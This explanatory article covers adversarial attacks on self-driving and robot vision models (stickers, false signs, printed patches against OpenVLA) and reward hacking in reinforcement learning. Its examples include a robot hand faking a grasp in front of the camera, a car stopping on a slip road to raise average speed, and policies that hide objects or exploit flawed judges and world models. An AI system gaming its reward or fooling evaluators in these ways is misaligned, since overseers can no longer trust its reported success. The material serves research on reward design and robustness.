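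An attack could also have gone unrecognised. A sticker that looks like graffiti would not attract an investigator's attention, and the records needed to identify an attack belong to the manufacturer. Feldman and colleagues note that neither the industry nor the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had disclosed the technical causes of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked those cars, but outsiders had no way to check. When the researchers reported their results to Tesla, it thanked them but said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding security reports.

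Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf's Denver report. That record is weak evidence of whether attacks would work, because perhaps no skilled attacker has tried one.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training, the best-established defence, adds attacks to the training itself. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two calculations:

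$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For every training image $x$ with label $y$, an inner search tries to find the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer step then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that altered image. If the inner search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search.

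The method only partly works. The standard test uses tiny photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each pixel by about 3% of its range. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack, a record at the time. The same network got about 94% of unaltered photographs right, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99%, so the defence raised the error rate on unaltered photographs at least sixfold. Street scenes are harder than this test, and a sticker changes a few pixels by much more than 3%. When researchers trained a robot arm's model against camera attacks, as described earlier, it also improved far more against some attacks than against others.

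Certified patch defences give a mathematical guarantee, but only against patches up to a chosen size. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers part of the image with a mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. It lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, but it has to run the classifier dozens of times per image.

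The guarantee is hard to apply to traffic signs. On a camera with 1,280 by 960 pixels and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide and 30 metres away appears 25 pixels across. A square mask that covers 2% of the image is about 157 pixels across. This mask hides the whole sign, so the detector's output changes just as much for a real sign as for a false one.

Other defences try to find and remove the suspicious area. Ma and colleagues tested three of them against their false signs on a public detector. Without a defence, the attack had worked in 82% of simulated cases on that detector.

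| Defence | Attack success | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NutNet stopped the most attacks but also removed nearly all the real signs, which makes it useless in a car. NAPGuard did not remove real signs, but it had no measurable effect on false ones. The false signs look so natural that neither program could separate them from real ones. A fourth defence, ContraNet, compares an image's meaning with the features the detector relies on. It caught the false signs without text but missed those with text.

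Consistency checks over time use the fact that a real object stays in place while the car approaches. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites several that are meant to detect sensor spoofing. In the simplest form, the car accepts a sign only after detecting it several times. Suppose it requires five detections in the 20 independent moments of the earlier example. A false sign that works 10% of the time is then accepted in 4% of approaches instead of 88%. But the same rule makes real signs easier to hide. Under the 90% hiding attack, a real sign is visible only 10% of the time, so the chance that the car fails to accept it rises from 12% to 96%.

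Requiring several detections before the car accepts a sign also makes it more likely to miss real signs in bad weather. If fog reduces the chance of detecting a real sign to 30% at each moment, a car that needs one detection misses the sign in fewer than one approach in a thousand, while a car that needs five detections misses it in 24% of approaches. Waiting also delays the car's response, and at 60 km/h a car covers 17 metres in one second. A short wait should still be worthwhile against an image that flashes up for half a second, but it would do little against the false signs of Ma and colleagues, which most of the public detectors they tried recognised in over 80% of images.

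### Robots built on public models

The failed attacks on production cars are weak evidence about robot arms. Anyone can download OpenVLA or π0, calculate an attack pattern from the model's actual parameters and test it thousands of times in private before printing it. The arm's camera often has a fixed position, so the pattern doesn't have to work at many distances. The arm also has no equivalent of a car's memory of a stop sign, so a single clear image doesn't defeat the attack. These differences help explain why a printed patch made OpenVLA fail most of its attempts on a real arm, while nearly all the stickers failed on the cars. The earlier tests on adapted versions of OpenVLA suggest that further training by the robot's developer may not stop these attacks.

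An attacker has to get the patch into the robot's workspace, which is harder in a locked factory than beside a public road. Publishing a model also lets defenders look for its weaknesses, although a patch they find may keep working until the developer retrains the model.

Keeping a car's software secret protects the car only until an attacker gains access to that software. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, researchers from Tencent Keen Security Lab had full administrator access to a Tesla's Autopilot computer. Anyone with a car and similar skills could try to gain the same access, which would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

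Carmakers could also lose this protection by changing their designs. The signs with written commands described earlier worked on general-purpose vision-language models. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* points out that cars now on sale use proprietary and often more specialised vision systems, so those experiments don't show that these cars are vulnerable. If a manufacturer builds its planner on a public model instead, an attacker can prepare an attack on the car the same way as one on a robot arm.

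## Why does reinforcement learning produce controllers that do the wrong thing?

Reward hacking needs no attacker. Suppose a simulated motorway has nine cars on it and a tenth, controlled by a learned policy, on the slip road. The designer wants everyone to have a short journey, so they reward the policy for the average speed of all ten cars. If the tenth car merges, the others make room and all ten average 80 km/h. If it stops on the slip road for good, the other nine drive at 100 km/h and the average over all ten is 90 km/h. The policy therefore earns more reward by stopping the car, even though the car never arrives.

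The speeds are only illustrative, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observed this behaviour in a traffic simulator. Average speed was a proxy, meaning a quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. Reward hacking happens when training replaces $\pi$ with a policy $\pi'$ for which

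$$J(\pi', \tilde R) > J(\pi, \tilde R) \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi', R) < J(\pi, R)$$

### How rarely is a proxy safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if no policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In its example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

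That second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the robot could also choose to clean only the attic, with a 50% chance of success. This would earn half a point on average, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing. The proxy would therefore give a higher score to a 50% chance of one clean room than to a certainty of one.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost everywhere. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often a policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less, the total reward is

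$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

A small change to the policy changes these counts by $\Delta(s,a)$, which changes the true total by $\sum \Delta R$ and the proxy total by $\sum \Delta \tilde R$. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same total, some combination of changes raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A robot that can choose its actions with any probabilities can make that combination of changes. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't rule this out.

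Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, but this exception is little help for a neural network, whose parameters can vary continuously. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem and proves a similar impossibility for learned simulators, without the exception for finite lists.

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may not find it. The definition also counts pairs that pose no practical concern. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a policy that solves climate change, which would earn a dishwashing robot a low proxy reward and a high true one, but which a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover. Their result rules out a general guarantee against hacking but doesn't establish how often hacking occurs.

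Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road for good, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed does go with shorter journeys. Their definition therefore begins with a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

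$$r = \operatorname{corr}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big(\tilde R(s,a),\, R(s,a)\big) > 0$$

Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose a robot's base policy completes 60% of its tasks. Training raises this to 80%, then lowers it to 70% while the proxy keeps rising. The drop from 80% to 70% makes the proxy hackable under the stricter definition, but it isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because 70% is still better than the base policy.

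The correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives almost no weight to blocked slip roads, so it can be high no matter how bad the blockages are. Test miles have the same weakness. In five simulated tasks where reward hacking was already known or likely, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base.

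### A humanoid that would not stand still

A designer can measure the right thing and still get the wrong behaviour because of the shape of the formula. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg, to move at a commanded speed. When the command was zero, the robot earned

$$r(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which it drifts. Standing still earns 1. Drifting at 0.2 m/s earns $e^{-0.16}$, which is still 0.85. The trained robot crept forward every time it received the command to stand.

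The cause is the slope of the reward near zero:

$$\frac{dr}{dv} = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

The slope of $e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$ is zero at $v = 0$, so a slight drift barely reduces the reward. A drift of 0.01 m/s loses 0.0004 points, and a drift ten times as fast loses about a hundred times as much. At low enough speeds, a benefit proportional to speed outweighs this loss. For instance, the robot may balance more easily when stepping slightly forward than when standing still. If this adds 0.3 points per m/s at low speeds, the total, $e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + 0.3v$, peaks at about 0.038 m/s, which takes the robot more than two metres in a minute.

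In general, a benefit of $k$ points per m/s puts the best speed at about $k\sigma^2/2$ when $k$ is small. A smaller benefit causes a slower drift, but any benefit moves the best speed away from zero. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.1 would make the drift 25 times slower. But a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would then earn practically nothing, even if it slowed down a little, so training would have little to guide it.

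Bora instead added a penalty of $1.5\,|v|$, which applies only when the command is zero. Unlike the smooth reward, this penalty has the same slope at every speed. In the example, the total slope at zero becomes 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, so any drift lowers the score. The fix works as long as the penalty per m/s exceeds the reward gained per m/s. After the change, the humanoid still drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The formula describes the best possible policy, which training only approximates.

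### A twisted waist and a gate that never refused

A controller can also go wrong because the reward leaves something out. For rough ground, Bora removed a penalty on the humanoid's waist joint, because the penalty came from the settings of another robot, which turns at its hips. The reward then had no term for the waist, and the humanoid walked with its waist constantly twisted to the 45° limit. If the reward ignores a joint's angle and turning further gives even a slight advantage, training moves the joint all the way to its mechanical limit.

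This problem was not visible in the logs. The twisted robot earned an average reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for a corrected version, and fell in 2.8% of trials instead of 5.3%. By these measures it walked better, and the twist may have helped it balance. But it violated a requirement that nobody had put into the reward, that a joint should not press constantly against its stop. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns points for matching it.

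The reward is not the only number that can mislead a developer. Training often gets harder in stages, with a gate that lets the robot advance once it performs well enough. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg, and the gate allowed a larger movement whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, stayed below 0.25 radians (14°). The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians. If it did so for 30% of the movement, this added only

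$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.03}{10} \approx 0.03$$

radians to the average. For the hip alone to fail the test, it would have had to miss by more than 8 radians, which is over a full turn. The gate approved all seven increases while the robot kept both feet on the ground. A rule against falling didn't help either, because a robot with both feet down doesn't fall.

Bora replaced the average with the largest error of any joint the movement uses, and required the lifted foot to carry almost no weight. Another recommendation is to count how often a gate rejects an attempt, since a gate that passes every attempt gives no information about the robot's skill.

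The robot also had to copy a movement that no reward or gate could make stable. The movement placed the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so the robot would have toppled. Seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration failed to produce a proper leg lift. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° in that movement removed nearly all of the offset.

This is a single-author study of one simulated robot with one random seed, so its measured improvements may not carry over to other machines. The argument about slopes doesn't depend on those measurements, and readers can check it by hand.

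### A hand, a brick and a bicycle

Researchers have described several cases in which their own robots exploited a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, and these choices supplied the reward. In one task, a robot hand had to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, according to the researchers' own account, which is quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories.

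From a single viewpoint, a hand hovering in front of an object looks much like a hand grasping it. The evaluators therefore approved both, and hovering is far easier to learn than grasping. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and put it on another within 7.5 seconds. The basic reward, one point for a finished stack, is too rare to learn from because an untrained arm almost never stacks the bricks by accident. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra points for partial progress. In a 2020 article, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind reported that when one of these depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, the arm turned the brick upside down.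 This put the bottom face one brick's height above the table, about where it would be if the brick were on top of the other one.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described the oldest of the three examples, a simulated bicycle that had to learn to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If each metre closer earns one point and the goal is 100 metres away, riding straight there earns 100 points. A circle 30 metres across earns about 30 points a lap, because the bicycle loses no points on the half that leads away, so four laps earn more than reaching the goal.

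### What potential-based shaping guarantees

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that can't create such loops. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the robot for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, as before. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. If we ignore $\gamma$, the bicycle gains a point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses one for each metre it moves away, so a full lap earns nothing overall.

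With $\gamma$ included, the shaping rewards over a run of $T$ steps still cancel, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the other term shrinks towards zero over a long run. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may give a worse policy the highest total, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

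The guarantee covers only the terms the designer adds to the original reward. If that reward is average speed, blocking the slip road is still the best policy, whichever potential function the designer chooses.

Short trials can also be a problem, because the end term may not have shrunk much. If the brick's potential is the height of its bottom face, an arm that flips the brick and leaves it flipped until time runs out keeps some of the points. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every trial, which cancels those points.

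The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that for several common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A potential is thus a first guess that training corrects, and a poor guess can slow learning. Designers may also struggle to express useful advice as a potential.

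### Cases outside the simulator

The hand, the brick and the bicycle were all simulated, but two stories in *AI Finds A Way* involve physical equipment. In one, DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center to train a policy to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The policy kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, the physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team retrained the policy without control of those coils, and the new policy worked without the strain.

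Here the reward measured plasma stability correctly. It contained nothing about strain because a human engineer would never have considered using those coils.

In the other case, from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best designs, to configure a real circuit. They wanted an oscillator with a steady 25 kHz signal. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, and over that time the signals looked steady enough. An evolutionary algorithm isn't reinforcement learning, so the case suggests that the problem comes from searching for a high score, whatever the method.

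Training programs for simulated humanoids often end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, mainly to save time. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule while looking for varied ways of walking. Their humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the floor.

Dharna and colleagues collected these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often reward hacking happens. It does show that the fix is often to change something other than the reward. Fixing the hand required giving its evaluators a clearer picture, and fixing the reactor required giving the policy control of fewer coils.

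### Do stronger learners exploit flawed rewards more?

Pan and colleagues designed nine deliberately flawed "proxy" rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing a video game. They trained policies of different sizes on these rewards, the largest with roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger policies generally scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward, which fell with five of the nine proxies.

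In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly once models reached a particular size. In the traffic simulator, small models merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the slip road. A developer who tested only small models would have had no warning of this. The true reward also fell with longer training in the video game, after an initial rise, and with finer control over the cars' acceleration in the traffic simulator.

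The type of flaw seems to matter. Four of the rewards measured the right things but gave one of them the wrong weight, and only one of those four rewards caused a fall. The other five measured a different quantity or only part of the road network, and four of them caused a fall. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, and since Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real designers go wrong.

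More capable agents don't always do worse under a flawed reward. One flawed reward in the video game favored keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game, which was the true reward.

Dharna and colleagues describe a recent case from the video game NetHack, in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier agents, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating something that causes hallucinations, which made a nearby monster look like the Oracle. Earlier methods hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better.

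In Minecraft, by contrast, one agent exploited a glitch that earned points for tools it had not made, while a version trained on recordings of people making tools properly did not. The researchers think an agent stops using the glitch once it can earn more by making real tools. If so, more skilled agents abandon loopholes that earn less than the intended behaviour but find those that earn more, so they are safer only if the intended behaviour earns the most.

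### Keeping the policy close to ordinary behaviour

If a proxy is reliable only under ordinary behaviour, training can penalise the policy for straying from it. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ describes how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $\chi^2$ rises steeply when the policy spends time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. They proved that with a suitable $\lambda$, if this whole expression is higher than it is for the base policy, the true reward is higher too.

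Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in individual actions instead. This can fail for a controller, because small differences add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. A steering policy that pulls half a degree to the left has the same problem.

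The table gives the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. The last column comes from training on the true reward directly, which a designer normally can't do.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
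| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Plant-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The first three tasks come from experiments by Pan and colleagues. In all four, penalising unusual situations prevented the collapse and produced a policy that outperformed the base policy. For traffic and insulin, the improvement was about 85% of that from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic it was only 11%. The penalty also discourages good policies that nobody has tried, because they depart from ordinary behaviour.

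These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to make that choice would need a proxy less. The theory suggests a value for $\lambda$, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the designer can only estimate.

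## Does reward hacking reach real robots?

Most of the reward hacking described so far happened in simulation, although the fusion policy strained a real reactor. A hack can reach a robot if a policy trained in simulation depends on an error in the simulated physics. It can also arise when a camera-based model classifies the robot's attempts as successes or failures, because training may settle on behaviour that the model misclassifies as success.

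### Errors in simulated physics

A simulator moves time forward in small steps, which can create energy from nothing. Suppose a simulated foot reaches the floor at 2 metres per second, each step lasts 2 milliseconds, and the floor acts as a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 100,000 newtons per metre. One step later, the foot is 4 mm inside the floor and hasn't slowed down, but the spring now holds

$$\tfrac{1}{2} k x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100{,}000 \times 0.004^2 = 0.8 \text{ joules}$$

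The spring then pushes the foot back up with energy the robot never supplied. Simulators add damping to remove most of this energy, but training favours any gait that keeps some of it.

Even random simulator errors become a problem when training selects for a high score. Suppose training compares 1,000 gaits that would all move the real robot at 1 metre per second, and the simulated speeds are each off by about 0.1 metres per second. The fastest gait in simulation will seem to reach about 1.3 metres per second, because picking the highest score also picks an unusually large overestimate.

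The difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the simulation-to-reality gap. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists causes including motors that behave differently once they heat up, irregular communication delays, and soft feet that most simulators treat as rigid. It also describes how a policy can exploit features that exist only in the simulator and then fail immediately on the robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) also identifies motor behaviour, delays and ground contact as major causes of failed transfers from simulation to real robots.

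Several walking robots have failed in this way. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) describes two policies that made a real humanoid's feet collide, although one had seemed robust in simulation. The baseline policy had trained with simulated motors that delivered exactly the requested torque, but the real motors did not. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that could mistake a sudden stop on flat ground for a collision with an obstacle, and could fall if it then walked backwards.

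These failures don't prove reward hacking. A policy can fail because it was never trained with weak motors, even if the simulator's perfect motors gave its gait no advantage over others. To show exploitation, a researcher would have to correct the simulator's error and check whether training still produces the same gait.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different settings such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay. If $\xi$ stands for one set of settings, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

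$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Suppose a sliding gait reaches 1.3 metres per second when the friction coefficient is 0.5 but makes the robot fall at 0.3 and 0.7, while a stepping gait reaches 1.0 at all three. In a simulator fixed at 0.5, sliding is faster. If training uses the three values equally often and a fall counts as zero speed, sliding averages only 0.43 metres per second, so stepping is faster overall.

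A gait can have the highest average reward and still fail in a dangerous minority of cases. If the sliding gait worked in 80% of the versions, but the robot fell and earned nothing in the rest, the gait would average 1.04 and again score highest. Widening the range of settings can rule out such gaits but may also produce a slow, overcautious policy.

Randomisation also can't expose an error that every version of the simulation shares. If all the simulated feet are rigid, changing the friction won't reveal that a gait depends on rigid feet. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, widening the range of settings as the policy improved. The real hand solved the cube from the hardest scrambles in only about 20% of attempts.

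Another approach adjusts the simulator until it reproduces recordings from the real robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt at this on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it walked backwards. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward walking, and the method couldn't find settings that reproduced the falls. Policies trained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way as the original policy.

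### How accurate are camera-based judges?

Training on a real robot avoids errors in simulated physics, but it still requires a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Developers increasingly use a vision-language model for this, giving it the instruction and a video of the attempt.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which were recorded on real robots. About three quarters of the failures were not staged. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

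The five judges fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest. In every direct comparison, the fine-tuned judge also did worse than its base model. One judge, RoboReward-8B, scored 0.62 here, although *RoboReward* (2026) ranks it first of 22 models on its developers' benchmark. The two tests use different scoring, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning can make a judge better on data like its training set and worse elsewhere.

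Judges did best when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. They did worst on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg has gone all the way into a hole. No judge scored above 0.60 on these tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues traced many of one model's errors to its tendency to answer "success" when the video was ambiguous. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrasing the instruction can also change the reward for the same robot motion.

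### How training selects a judge's mistakes

Suppose a robot has to put a cup into a bin, and its judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. At the start, the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. In another 60, the cup ends up behind the bin, where the camera can't see it, and the judge approves 57 of these (95%). It also approves 150 of the other 840 failures (about 18%). In total, it approves 207 of the 900 failures, or 23%, which matches its 77% accuracy on failures.

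Now suppose that each round of training makes the robot repeat the kinds of attempt that the judge approved, in the same proportions.

| Training rounds | Cup in the bin | Cup hidden behind it | Other failures | Judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6% | 84% | 28% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 53% | 49% |
| 2 | 42% | 39% | 19% | 73% |
| 3 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 92% |

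During the first three rounds, real successes become more common, so even a developer who checks the success rate would think training is working. But hiding the cup earns approval more reliably than putting it in the bin, so hiding eventually becomes the main behavior, and the judge's approval rate rises throughout training.

If the judge approved hidden cups only 60% of the time, real successes would eventually dominate, but hidden cups would still become more common at first. An outcome initially becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if real successes score higher.

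### From a simulated drawer to a real one

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this early stage and then tested the resulting policies on a real arm. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, using scores from a learned reward model called Robometer as the reward. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average, and attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61. Both scores were well above the average of 0.32 for all attempts, so training should make both kinds of attempt more common.

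In simulation, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. They then ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

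| Reward used in training | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-drawer failures differ by 14.2 points between the Robometer and completion policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. This is good evidence that a flawed learned reward can cause a physical robot to make a particular mistake more often, although it comes from only one task on one arm.

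Whether the robot became worse overall depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. On the real arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 15.9 points. If each such failure does more than 0.42 times as much harm as a success does good, the robot was more useful before training. Opening the wrong kitchen drawer may do almost no harm, but a robot that hands over the wrong medicine could do serious harm.

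Robometer's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it recognized one specific mistake. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, which is little better than chance. *RoboReward* found in simulation that more accurate judges generally led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two results are compatible because a more accurate judge can raise the success rate while still rewarding a particular mistake.

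### Robots that learn from a judge alone

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the policy could already open drawers sometimes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started from random movements on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, and used a judge's score as the only reward. The robot reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini.

Most of the other policies trained with these judges earned high scores without completing the task. The judges sometimes counted a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as grasping it, and the policies learned to produce such views. The evidence comes mostly from simulation, since each real task had only one training run. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a nut-assembly policy collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the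 task.

*RoboReward* provides a cleaner comparison. It trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, using rewards from either a person or a learned judge, and tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The choice of judge mattered, but the success rates can't show whether the weaker policies exploited false approvals or received too little useful feedback to learn from.

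### Training inside a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, often as video. Developers can use one in place of a simulator to train a policy on predicted attempts. But each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can grow. An error that grows by 3% per step is about 19 times as large after 100 steps.

World models also tend to predict success, perhaps because their training data contain mostly successful attempts. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model's video shows the carton rising. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 484 action sequences that had failed in a conventional simulator. After further training on the standard data, the model still predicted success for 80% of them. In a similar test on a real Franka arm, the figure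 was 90%.

The researchers then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, executed them to see which failed, and trained the models on the results. This reduced false predictions of success to an average of 38% in simulation and to 33% on the real arm. But in the main simulated test, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. The researchers measured predictions and did not train a policy to exploit them.

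*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a policy that exploited errors in the world model it was trained in. After one round of training, the policy moved the gripper in front of a cube instead of grasping it properly, because the model predicted such movements poorly. Refining the world model with recordings of the policy's actual attempts led to more precise grasps.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also updated their world model with new attempts. They started many imagined attempts close to the critical moment, such as just before a grasp, to leave fewer steps for errors to build up. On simulated tabletop tasks, success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method given the same number of attempts outside the world model. They also used a better video model, which may account for some of the difference.

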